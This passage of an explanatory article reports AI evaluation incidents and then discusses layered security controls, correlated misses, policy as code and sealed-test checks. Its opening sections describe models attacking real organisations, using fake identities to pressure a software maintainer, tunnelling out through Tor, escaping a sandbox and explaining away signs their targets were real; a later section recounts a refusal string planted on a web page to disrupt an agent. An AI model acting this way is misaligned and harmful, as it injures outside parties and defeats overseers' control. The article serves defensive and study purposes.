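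The number of intrusions is also unclear. Irregular has not given a total, and traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Woodward told The Record that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents, which seems right, particularly from the perspective of the organisations that the models broke into.

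### The UK test that was meant to be online

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, but its monitoring caught it within days. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models attempted simulated hacking challenges over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

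In 10 of the runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

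This was much faster than the discovery of Irregular's gap, partly because AISI ran the test on its own systems and its own security team was watching them. AISI was also lucky that the model used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, because it might have taken longer to notice an ordinary connection. There was also more to notice, since 8% of AISI's runs involved unsanctioned actions. AISI admits that it had only general security monitoring, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner.

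AISI had intended internet access to be on, so comparing the settings with the design would not have revealed a problem with it. AISI's monitoring detected suspicious activity, not a wrong setting. The mistake was in the design, because AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Some runs also had a separate misconfiguration, a faulty prompt that led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope.

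### Operational failure or misaligned models?

Anthropic has changed its view of the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The models had been instructed to attack and told they were offline, so it seemed fairly reasonable for them to treat everything they found as part of the exercise.

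By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned. It described biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that its targets were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

The best evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from the incident, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the malicious package, but with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from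 about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before.

Telling the model bluntly that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, so it could respond to the truth when the evidence was unambiguous. These experiments used simulated responses and AI graders, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between conditions.

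Google, by contrast, doesn't regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), and the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Gemini may have behaved better than Mythos 5, but Google has published far less evidence than Anthropic, and a setup error is less embarrassing than misalignment for a company that makes models.

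In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still acted against real people. This makes it harder to blame its behaviour in Irregular's test entirely on the false statement about internet access. The comparison is imperfect, because AISI's challenge was hard and some of its prompts were faulty.

The two explanations are compatible. The open connection let the models reach real systems, and their reasoning led them to attack what they found. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and it has since asked its testing partners to follow stricter rules.

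METR has agreed to conduct an independent investigation of all four of Anthropic's incidents. It has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks from around early September and could be extended, and METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, but as of November 3 it had not announced a publication date.

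## Why the two controls tend to miss the same gaps

Suppose a company's security review and its runtime monitoring each miss one configuration gap in eight. If they miss gaps independently, only one gap in 64 gets past both, but more will if they tend to miss the same ones. Assuming independence can therefore make several mediocre safeguards look extremely safe together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the chance of a safety failure falls from one in a hundred to one in ten billion if several safeguards would all have to fail and do so independently.

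Review and monitoring are probably not independent. A gap that review has missed may be more likely than other gaps to escape monitoring, because the two controls often rely on the same information and some gaps are hard for anyone to find.

### What review and monitoring share

Both controls usually start from the same inventory of systems. If a system such as the sales team's trade-fair chatbot isn't on it, both will miss any gap there, however good the reviewers and analysts are.

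Review and monitoring often rely on the same design document, too. The retailer's reviewers relied on its claim that the filter covers everything, and the security team presumably did as well, since it wrote no alert for an unfiltered route. When the upload route made the claim false, neither group had a reason to check it again.

A company may also draw up a single list of threats, which testers use to plan their attacks and analysts use to write alert rules. If the retailer's list includes abusive messages but not abusive files, the testers won't upload an abusive file and the analysts won't write a rule to detect one.

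In a small company, one engineer may configure the gateway, answer the reviewers' questions and choose which events to log. If that engineer misunderstands how the gateway attaches filters, the mistake will affect all three jobs. A larger company can create a similar problem by having one AI model both review changes and read alerts. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that if related models write and review code without a separate specification, the chance that both miss a fault approaches the chance that a single model misses it.

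Experimental support for this is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that an AI model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But that combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the improvement may have come from that model being the better reviewer.

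Finally, each control may be weaker because people trust the other. Reviewers who are short of time may approve a system because they expect monitoring to catch any problems, and analysts may dismiss odd traffic because reviewers approved the system. Anthropic often checked only a sample of transcripts after its 2026 security tests, probably partly because it believed the tests were sealed.

Separating the two controls completely may not be the best solution. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, examine the same problem for teams that build duplicate versions of safety software. Such teams often have similar educations, use the same reference books and receive the same corrections to the specification. A correction removes an error from every team's work, but it may also lead them all to see the problem the same way. Boeing decided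 against duplicate application software for its 777 aircraft because isolating the teams would have impeded communication. Salako and Strigini treat this as a trade-off, and sharing an inventory between security review and monitoring involves one too. One accurate list is better for both controls than two poor ones, but both will miss any system that isn't on it.

### The mathematics of hard gaps

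Even two controls with nothing in common would tend to miss the same gaps, because some gaps are harder to find than others. The theory comes from software reliability research in the 1980s. Engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even if the teams work separately, their versions should generally fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the argument to methods of finding faults.

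Let θ be the probability that a control misses a gap of a given kind. It might be low for a storage bucket open to the public and high for a missing line in a gateway's configuration file. Suppose that two controls have the same θ for each kind of gap, and that on any particular gap, one control's result doesn't affect the other's. The probability that both miss that gap is θ × θ, or θ². For a gap chosen at random, it is the average of θ² over all gaps, written E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs between gaps, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives

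E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product of the two controls' miss rates. Because a variance is never negative, the true probability that both controls miss a gap is at least as high as this product. The two are equal only if every gap is equally hard to find.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one set of conditions, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, each has a 60% chance. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if their results were independent, even though neither coin affects the other. This is because seeing one coin land tails makes it more likely that the conditions favour tails. Similarly, learning that review missed a gap makes it more likely that the gap is hard to find.

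The effect is much larger when most cases are easy and a few are hard. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, which uses a made-up distribution, a majority vote needs 17 program versions to be as reliable as five would be if they failed independently.

Review and monitoring are different kinds of control, so they need separate miss probabilities, θ₁ and θ₂. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions developed by different methods. In terms of gaps, their result is

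E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if gaps that are hard for one control to find tend to be hard for the other. If one control tends to find what the other misses, the covariance is negative, and fewer gaps get past both than independence predicts.

Review and monitoring should complement each other to some extent, since review can catch gaps that produce no events and monitoring can catch changes after launch. Shared inventories and design documents have the opposite effect, making the two controls more likely to miss the same gaps. There appear to be no published measurements of both controls on the same set of gaps in AI services, so the size of the covariance between their misses is unknown. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between software versions instead of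 assuming there is none, and the same caution seems right for review and monitoring.

Positive covariance doesn't make either control redundant. Suppose reviewing twice would leave as many gaps as monitoring twice. Littlewood and colleagues proved in 2000 that doing each once would then leave fewer gaps, as long as some gaps are harder to catch with one control than with the other.

### An example with invented numbers

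Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 configuration gaps. Of these, 900 are ordinary, such as a default password on a listed server, and review and monitoring each miss 5% of them. The other 100 are hard to find, such as one on an unlisted server, and each control misses 80% of them.

Review misses 45 ordinary gaps and 80 hard ones, for a total of 125, the one in eight we started with. If the two controls failed independently, monitoring would also miss one in eight of these, and about 16 of the original 1,000 gaps (1.6%) would survive both. But monitoring misses 64 of the 80 hard gaps and about two of the 45 ordinary ones. About 66 gaps (6.6%), nearly all of them hard, therefore survive both controls, roughly four times as many as if the controls failed independently.

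The formula gives the same result. The square of the average is 0.125² = 0.0156, the variance is 0.0506, and their sum is 0.0662. Squaring the average alone leaves out the variance, which accounts for most of the surviving gaps.

These figures also show why a company can easily overestimate its protection. If it tests each control on a typical mixture of gaps, it will correctly find that each catches 87.5% of them. But monitoring catches only 47% of the gaps that review missed, which are the ones that matter once the system is live.

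### Adding a third control

If the company added a third control much like the first two, such as a second review from the same documents, about 51 gaps, or 5.1%, would remain. If the controls missed gaps independently, the expected number would be two. The third control would catch almost all the ordinary gaps left by the first two, but there were only about two of those.

Now suppose the company adds outside probing instead, which misses 60% of ordinary gaps and 30% of hard ones. It might miss so many ordinary gaps because they involve settings that an outsider can't reach, and do better on hard gaps because it doesn't rely on the company's inventory or design document. Outside probing would miss 57% of all gaps, far more than review or monitoring, but adding it to them would leave only about 21 gaps, or 2.1%.

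| Controls | Ordinary gaps left, of 900 | Hard gaps left, of 100 | All gaps left, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 45.0 | 80.0 | 125.0 |
| Outside probing | 540.0 | 30.0 | 570.0 |
| Review and monitoring | 2.3 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Review and outside probing | 27.0 | 24.0 | 51.0 |
| Review, monitoring and a similar third control | 0.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Review, monitoring and outside probing | 1.4 | 19.2 | 20.6 |

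Review and outside probing together do about as well as three similar controls. The covariance between them is negative, so they leave 51 gaps, compared with the 71 expected if they were independent.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that probing misses only 30% of hard gaps. Some hard gaps, such as an excessive permission on an internal account, may be impossible to see from outside. If probing always misses half of the hard gaps and misses 30% of the rest, the three controls together leave 43 gaps instead of 21. Probing leaves fewer gaps than a third control similar to the first two as long as it misses less than about 78% of hard gaps. A very different control is therefore not worth choosing if it misses too many of the gaps the others leave.

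### What experiments found

The best-known test of independence used programs rather than security controls. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how, in the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it and ran it on a million more.

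The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of those angles. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had used and which they had corrected. They thought some parts of the problem might be harder than others, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as difficult.

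Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. At least two of the 48 programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same tests. Many had mistakenly used the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

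When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs decide by majority vote, the average number of failures still fell, from 387 to 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the rest averaged about 416 failures each. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared. Similarly, in the two-class example, a second control removes nearly all the ordinary gaps but leaves most of the hard ones.

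An experiment on railway signalling software is more relevant to review and monitoring because it compared two ways of finding faults. Littlewood and colleagues used data from 27 students trained to check code by reading it and 36 trained to test it by running it. Each student examined two programs, each with eight planted faults. In the second program, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers missed another. The table shows the share of faults that different pairs of students would be expected to miss.

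| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, assuming independence | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs. On the second, it did better than independence predicts because the covariance was negative. However, Littlewood and colleagues calculated these figures from how often each group missed each fault, assuming that a checker and a tester would miss any particular fault independently. The experiment therefore shows that which faults are hard to find depends on the method, but it doesn't test this independence. Also, either method could in principle have found every planted fault, whereas monitoring cannot find some configuration gaps.

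### What the model assumes

The two-class example assumes that all hard gaps are equally hard. Suppose each control misses 60% of half of them and 100% of the other half. The average is still 80%, but about 70 gaps survive both review and monitoring instead of 66. Littlewood and colleagues found a similar effect when they sorted the 16 railway faults into two types and used only the average for each type. They estimated that two checkers would both miss 20.7% of faults, compared with 24.4% when calculated from individual faults. For a checker and a tester, the two methods gave almost the same answer, 18.8% and 18.9%. Class averages may therefore be good enough when the two controls are of different kinds, but they underestimate what similar controls leave behind. The close match for the checker and tester surprised the researchers and may not hold for other faults.

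The assumption that the two controls work independently on each gap is more doubtful, because a shared document can easily make it false. If reviewers and analysts read the same mistaken sentence, both may miss a gap that either would otherwise have had a fair chance of finding. In the extreme case, review and monitoring always miss the same 80 hard gaps, and about 82 gaps survive instead of 66.

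The example also counts every gap equally, although a missing log is usually less serious than an open customer database. Littlewood and colleagues show that essentially the same mathematics works if each fault is weighted by how often it causes a failure. A company could similarly weight gaps by likely harm, which might change the best combination of controls.

### Estimating θ from records

A company can't estimate θ for a single gap, because each gap usually occurs only once. It can estimate θ for a class of gaps, such as manual changes or missing lines in configuration files, if it records who first found each one. It has to define the classes by features of the gaps themselves, because if it defines a hard gap as one that both controls missed, the model will fit any set of records.

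Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 gaps of one class existed when reviewers examined the systems. The reviewers found 60, monitoring later found 10 more, and outsiders found the other 30. Monitoring therefore missed 30 of the 40 gaps that review had missed, or 75%. Multiplying review's 40% miss rate by this 75% gives 30%, the share that both missed. The multiplication is valid because the 75% covers only gaps that review had missed. The company should count gaps that appeared after the review separately, since the reviewers had no chance to find them.

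Such records leave out gaps that nobody has found, so they make both controls look better than they are. If another 20 gaps of the same class remain undiscovered, the two controls have missed 50 of 120, or 42%. The error is likely to be largest for hard gaps, which also have the fewest records. Planting harmless gaps, as the railway researchers planted faults, avoids this problem because the company knows how many it planted. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how closely the planted gaps resemble real ones.

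## Checks that run before release and on the live system

Review and monitoring miss many of the same gaps partly because both rely on the owner's description of the system. A company can rely less on that description by writing a test for each required protection and running it on the configuration files before release and on the live system afterwards.

### Protections written as tests

The retailer's design document requires everything a customer sends to pass through the moderation filter, but that requirement can't be run as a test. A testable version specifies the systems it covers, an action and the result that counts as a pass: "On every route that accepts customer input, a request containing the test phrase gets the filter's block message, and the filter logs it." Two engineers who run this test should get the same result, even if neither has read the design document.

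FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Its *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for automated testing of changes throughout deployment. FedRAMP also distinguishes between controls, which define a protection, and indicators, which measure whether it works in operation.

Writing the statement can expose a disagreement before anyone runs a test. For a sealed AI security test, the statement might be "from any machine in the exercise, an attempt to open a public website fails". If Irregular and its customers had agreed on that sentence for each test, they would probably have noticed that they had different ideas about internet access.

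Some protections are hard to write as checks. The rule "The assistant never reveals another customer's order" covers endless possible conversations, and a test can try only some of them.

### Policy as code

Policy as code means writing such requirements as rules that a program can evaluate. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (2026) describes a policy as a set of conditions that a dedicated engine checks before returning a result such as allow, warn or deny. Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine, uses rules written in a language called Rego. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating these rules like software by keeping old versions and testing each new one before use.

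The adoption study describes a rule that reads a Terraform plan, the list of changes the tool is about to make, and flags any server without a required tag. The retailer's rule would check the gateway's configuration file for the filter on every route that accepts customer input and return "deny" if any route lacked it. The release system would then refuse to deploy the upload route. This check would catch a missing line that people easily overlook in a list of changes. Reading the plan also helps with blank variables, because Terraform has filled in their values by the time it makes the plan.

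A rule can only check the facts it has fields for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a typical data access rule covers the user, the device and the resource but not the action. Such a rule could give the retailer's assistant access to an order without checking whether it is reading the order or refunding it.

Rules can also be wrong. *RegoMender* (2026) presents a tool that repairs Rego rules automatically, along with a collection of real fixes to faulty rules from 2,847 GitHub repositories. Each rule therefore needs its own tests, including at least one configuration file it should accept and one it should reject.

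### Running the program with its real settings

A setting can satisfy every rule and still make a program misbehave. To catch such settings, Sun and colleagues ran software's existing tests with the settings a company is about to deploy, instead of the ones the test's author chose. They call these modified tests ctests. They produced 7,974 ctests from the existing tests of five cloud systems and tried them on 64 real failures caused by configuration changes. The ctests caught 62 of the failures (96.9%). The original tests already existed in the versions that failed, so the operators could have caught these problems before deployment.

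In one of the examples, someone switched on authorisation checks in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. The setting was valid, but it exposed an unnoticed bug, and a later operation failed. A reviewer would probably have approved the change. After a failure like this, an operator in a hurry might well switch the checks off again.

The 96.9% figure comes from failures that users had already reported, so it is weaker evidence about gaps that cause no visible trouble. A ctest also takes its pass condition from an existing test. If no existing test checks that a stranger cannot log in, running the tests with different settings won't reveal a setting that lets strangers in.

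These tests have to be quick because settings change often. *Configuration Testing* (2019) cites a report that Facebook's engineers committed configuration changes thousands of times a day, more often than code changes. Sun and colleagues save time by running only the ctests that use a changed setting. Google has also built a tool for testing the deployment settings of Borg, the system that runs programs across its data centres. According to *Configuration testing for Borg at Google* (2023), hundreds of engineers use it.

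### Trying a change on a few live machines

Tests before release can't reproduce everything about the live system. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, describes a bug in the code that read data back from a shared cache. The test system had only a local cache, so the tests never ran that code. The study also found that many tests stay the same while the live system changes. In one organisation, a configuration change could go live worldwide in seconds, while a code change took hours or days because it went out one region at a time.

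Meta first tries configuration changes on a few live machines, which engineers call a canary test. In @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer gives the example of a service with twelve machines. Originally, the person making a change applied it to one machine, waited, and compared that machine's health with that of the other eleven. If it was worse, they withdrew the change, which had affected only a twelfth of the traffic. Meta later automated the process.

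At first, the owner of each service at Meta had to list the configuration files that the service's canary test should cover. The lists were hard to compile and went out of date, partly because a service may use software libraries that have their own configuration files. Meta replaced the lists with records of which files its servers read. It also looks for new services automatically and prepares a test for each that the owner only has to accept. The tests now protect over 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large problem.

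Adding more tests made it harder for safe changes to pass. A test on live traffic sometimes fails by chance, and one failure is enough to block a change. If n independent tests each pass a safe change with probability p, the chance that all of them pass it is pⁿ. With 100 tests that each pass a safe change 99% of the time, this is 37%. In a made-up example from @Scale, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three tests but a 23% chance of passing six. Most of the drop comes from one very unreliable test, and skipping it raises the 23% to 76%.

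Meta finds unreliable tests by running each one on a change to a file that no service reads. Such a change can't break anything, so any failure is a false alarm. Meta skips tests that fail too often this way, and has since seen one large problem that a skipped test might have caught.

The retailer's upload route would probably have passed a canary test that measured only errors and response times, because a route without a filter responds slightly faster and rejects fewer uploads. A test for missing protections has to include a request that the system should refuse.

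### Synthetic checks

Synthetic checks can harmlessly trigger a safeguard to test it. People have long tested antivirus programs with the EICAR file, a harmless file that the programs are designed to treat as malicious. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) compares this file to a string that Anthropic published for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, developers could send the string to trigger a refusal and see how their own software handled it.

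Anyone can use a published string. Frichette explains that an attacker who got it into any text the model read could force refusals until someone reset the conversation. In the case clawtom describes, someone put the string on a Wikipedia talk page that a scheduled AI agent read, and the agent's session ended every time it fetched the page. Frichette now keeps the description mainly for historical purposes, but a company that invents its own test phrase could have the same problem. The retailer should keep its phrase private, change it from time to time, and have the filter block only the message that contains it.

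If the filter has a special rule for the phrase, a block shows that messages reach the filter, but not that it still detects abuse. To test that, the retailer could also send a few realistic messages each day, such as a request for the address on an invented customer's order. A filter that uses a model will occasionally miss one, so it makes sense to repeat a failed test before alerting anyone.

Test traffic can also distort the logs. The retailer's filter blocks about 40 messages a day on the chat route, and an hourly check would add 24, a rise of 60%. The retailer can attach a secret marker to its tests so that it can leave them out of its charts. It should remove the marker before the message reaches the filter, so that the filter treats the test like any other message. An intruder who learned the marker could use it to keep their own messages out of the charts, but the retailer sends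 only 24 tests a day, so a 25th marked message would be worth investigating.

### Testing whether an alert arrives

A similar approach can test the monitoring itself. *From Lemons to Peaches* (2023) describes security chaos engineering, in which a team predicts how its people and systems will respond to a fault, then causes the fault and compares the response with the prediction. In one example, the team predicts that if someone opens a port by mistake, it will immediately detect the change, block it and raise an alert. Recording these outcomes separately is useful because a firewall may block the port while the alert goes to a former employee's inbox.

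*A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) lists corrupted data, worse service and financial losses among the dangers of deliberately causing faults in a live system. A security experiment that opens a port also risks a stranger finding it. A team can use a machine with no data on it and have the port close automatically after ten minutes. This is much safer but a little less informative, since the real servers may send their logs somewhere else.

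The synthetic check also needs testing. The retailer could set up a dummy route that has no filter and always gives the same fixed reply. The check should fail there every time, so a pass would mean the check is broken.

### Correcting drift automatically

A program can find drift without sending a test request, by comparing the live settings with the files. *RIVA* (2026), which uses AI agents to detect drift, points out that drift can begin when a tool first sets up a server. A bug in the tool, or an inconsistency in the cloud provider's interface, can leave a setting missing or wrong without producing an error message. It therefore makes sense to run the comparison right after each deployment as well as on a schedule.

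A program can also restore the declared settings whenever it finds a difference, but this can cause an outage. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), which draws on interviews at a major cloud provider, describes good reasons for engineers to bypass the files, such as fixing incidents or trying several settings without writing and deploying code for each. If an engineer widens a permission at 2 a.m. to get the retailer's checkout working again and the program restores the old permission at 2:10, the checkout will fail again, and the engineer may well switch the program off.

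The study's tool, NSYNC, instead copies changes from the live system back into the files. This preserves the engineer's fix, but it could also make a security gap permanent. If the engineer accidentally opened a server to everyone, the file would now list it as open, and later comparisons would show no difference between the file and the live system. The updated file should therefore be checked against the policy rules like any other.

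The best response to a misconfiguration depends on the setting. Automatic correction is sensible for a publicly accessible bucket of customer records, because closing public access is unlikely to break much and any delay leaves the records exposed. For a permission that a running service may depend on, it is usually safer to alert a person and let them grant an exception that expires after a day or two.

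### One rule file used twice

A company can also run its policy rules on the live settings instead of writing a separate set for posture scanning. This finds drift that breaks a rule, but any mistake in the rules affects both the check before release and the live scans. Suppose the retailer's rule requires the filter on every route of type "chat", and the upload route has type "file". The upload route would pass the check before release and every later scan, even without the filter.

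The synthetic check would still fail, because it tests the assistant's reply rather than the rule. Controls help most when they differ, so whoever writes the synthetic check should work from the testable statement without copying the rule's list of routes. This reduces the shared blind spot but doesn't remove it. If the statement covers customers' messages but omits messages from delivery companies, both checks will probably omit them too.

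### Comparing two inventories

To decide where to run these checks, a company needs a list of its systems. It can use certificate logs and internet search engines to build a second list of the systems that are visible from outside, then compare the two. A chatbot that the sales team set up for a trade fair might appear only on the outside list. Somebody has to find out who runs it and add it to the regular checks. A system that appears only on the company's own list may be switched off or properly hidden, but it may also be on an unusual port that the search engines rarely scan. A system on both lists may still have an open port that the company didn't know about, like the ones that exposed DeepSeek's database.

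The retailer has to confirm that it owns a system before testing it. Cloud providers reassign addresses, so one that belonged to the retailer last week may belong to someone else today. A familiar name doesn't prove ownership either, as the mix-up over the fictional company in Irregular's tests showed.

The retailer can compare its routes the same way. It can read the list of routes from the running gateway, add any address that answered a request in the past day, and look for any missing from the design document. Meta's experience with lists kept by hand suggests this will be more accurate than asking developers to report each new route.

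### Retesting after a change

A change to a route, key, tool or model can undo a working protection, so every such change should trigger the relevant tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New route | The route requires a login if it should, the filter blocks the test phrase, and the logs record the request |
| New or replaced key | The old key no longer works, and the new one opens only the intended services |
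| New tool | The tool's account can't do more than its task requires |
| New model or system prompt | The filter still works, and the model still refuses what the design forbids |

A test of a forbidden action needs care, because the action will succeed if the protection is missing. To test whether the assistant can issue refunds, the retailer should try a one-penny refund on an order it placed itself.

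Some changes won't trigger any test. When a developer enabled Gemini in a Google Cloud project, an old Maps key could gain access to it even though nobody had edited the key. The retailer therefore also has to repeat the tests on a schedule.

### The support assistant's hourly check

Suppose the retailer has no policy rule for its gateway, and the developers launch the upload route without the filter at 10:40 a.m. At 11:00 the hourly check reads the list of routes from the running gateway and finds two. It sends the test phrase to the chat route and gets the block message. It then sends the phrase in a small PDF to the upload route and gets an offer of help instead of the block message. The check fails and sends the engineer on call an alert with the name of the route.

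The engineer adds the missing line to the configuration file, deploys it and runs the check again at 11:30. The gap has been open for 50 minutes, and the failed check was the only sign of it.

The check could easily have gone wrong if it had sent the phrase to the upload route as plain text. The route would have rejected the phrase for not being a file, and a badly written check might have counted that as a block by the filter. The check should look for the filter's own message and a matching entry in the filter's log. If it finds a route it has no test for, it should report a failure instead of skipping the route. Customers can also upload photos, and the service may extract text from those with different software, so photo uploads need their own test.

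### Checking that an AI test is sealed

After the incidents with Irregular, Anthropic asked its testing partners to verify that each environment was isolated before every cybersecurity evaluation. The simplest check is to try opening a public website from a test machine, which takes seconds. By contrast, looking for incidents afterwards meant searching millions of transcripts.

A single connection test covers only one way out. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through an unknown vulnerability, which such a test would not have revealed. Anthropic therefore also asks partners to have the model examine the environment's configuration for weaknesses, then try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People have to supervise the trial closely, and it should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Partners should also confirm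 that each challenge is solvable, since models often look for other targets when they can't reach the intended one.

OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it is investing in automation that uses its models to attack its research environments continuously. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, lists new paths to the internet among the weaknesses that the company's testing agents found.

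Monitoring is still needed alongside these checks, because they can't show what a model will do during a real run. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and evaluation runs in which models used tools. It now monitors many more of them and aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A check that makes one web request uses far less, so there is little reason to leave it out.

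### How long gaps stay open

A gap's exposure time is the wait until a check finds it plus the time to repair it. Suppose a company checks every T days and the check always catches the gap. If the gap is equally likely to appear at any moment between two checks, the wait is anywhere from 0 to T days, with an average of T/2. If repairs take R days on average, then

mean exposure time = T/2 + R

The average number of gaps open at once is the rate at which new ones appear, λ, multiplied by this exposure time:

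open gaps = λ × (T/2 + R)

This is an example of Little's law, which also applies to customers in a shop. If 20 customers arrive each hour and stay for half an hour on average, the shop has 10 customers on average.

With four new gaps a month, λ is about 0.13 a day. Quarterly checks and 15-day repairs give a mean exposure time of about 60 days and leave about eight gaps open on average. Daily checks and three-day repairs reduce the mean exposure time to 3.5 days and the average number of open gaps to about half a gap, so no gaps are open on more than half of days.

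| Time between checks | Mean repair time | Mean exposure time | Average number of open gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 days | 60.5 days | 8.0 |
| 3 months | 3 days | 48.5 days | 6.4 |
| 1 day | 15 days | 15.5 days | 2.0 |
| 7 days | 3 days | 6.5 days | 0.9 |
| 1 day | 3 days | 3.5 days | 0.5 |
| 1 hour | 3 days | 3.0 days | 0.4 |

A company that checks quarterly gains most from checking more often. In Irregular's case, the earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic first reported was in April, and nobody noticed the open connection until late July. According to EconoTimes, the company then fixed it the same day, so nearly all the exposure time passed before anyone noticed the problem. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires providers to validate automated systems every seven or three days, which would make the average wait for the next check 3.5 or 1.5 days.

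A frequent check doesn't have to be very good. If each check has an independent chance p of catching the gap, it takes 1/p checks on average, and the mean wait becomes

T × (1/p − 1/2)

A daily check that catches a gap one time in twenty would find it after 19.5 days on average, while a quarterly check that always catches it would take about 45 days.

However, the chances usually aren't independent. If a check misses a gap because the server isn't on its list, it will miss it again tomorrow. Suppose one in ten of the company's new gaps is invisible to its daily check. About five of these will appear in a year, and they will all stay open unless something else reveals them. The company's records will show an average of 0.4 open gaps when there are more than five. Checking every hour won't find them, but comparing inventories or bringing in outside testers might.

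When checks run often, most of the time that a detectable gap stays open is the time it takes to repair it. The UK government has published figures for a service that scans public bodies' systems for weaknesses and tells the right people how to fix them. The Record reports that the median time to fix critical weaknesses in domain name records, which direct visitors to the right website, fell from about 50 days to eight. For other weaknesses, it fell only from 53 days to 32. *Government cuts cyber attack fix times* describes the earlier period of about 50 days as time in which a domain record weakness could go unnoticed, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from finding weaknesses sooner and how much from fixing them faster.

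## From an outside finding to a lasting repair

An automated check alerts an engineer the company chose in advance, but an outsider who finds a misconfiguration has to work out whom to tell. The misconfiguration remains until someone at the company takes responsibility for fixing it.

### What a company does with a report

Suppose the retailer has no hourly check, and a customer who works in security notices that the support assistant refuses a request in the chat window but answers the same request when it is in a PDF. She wants to report this, but the only contact on the website is the assistant.

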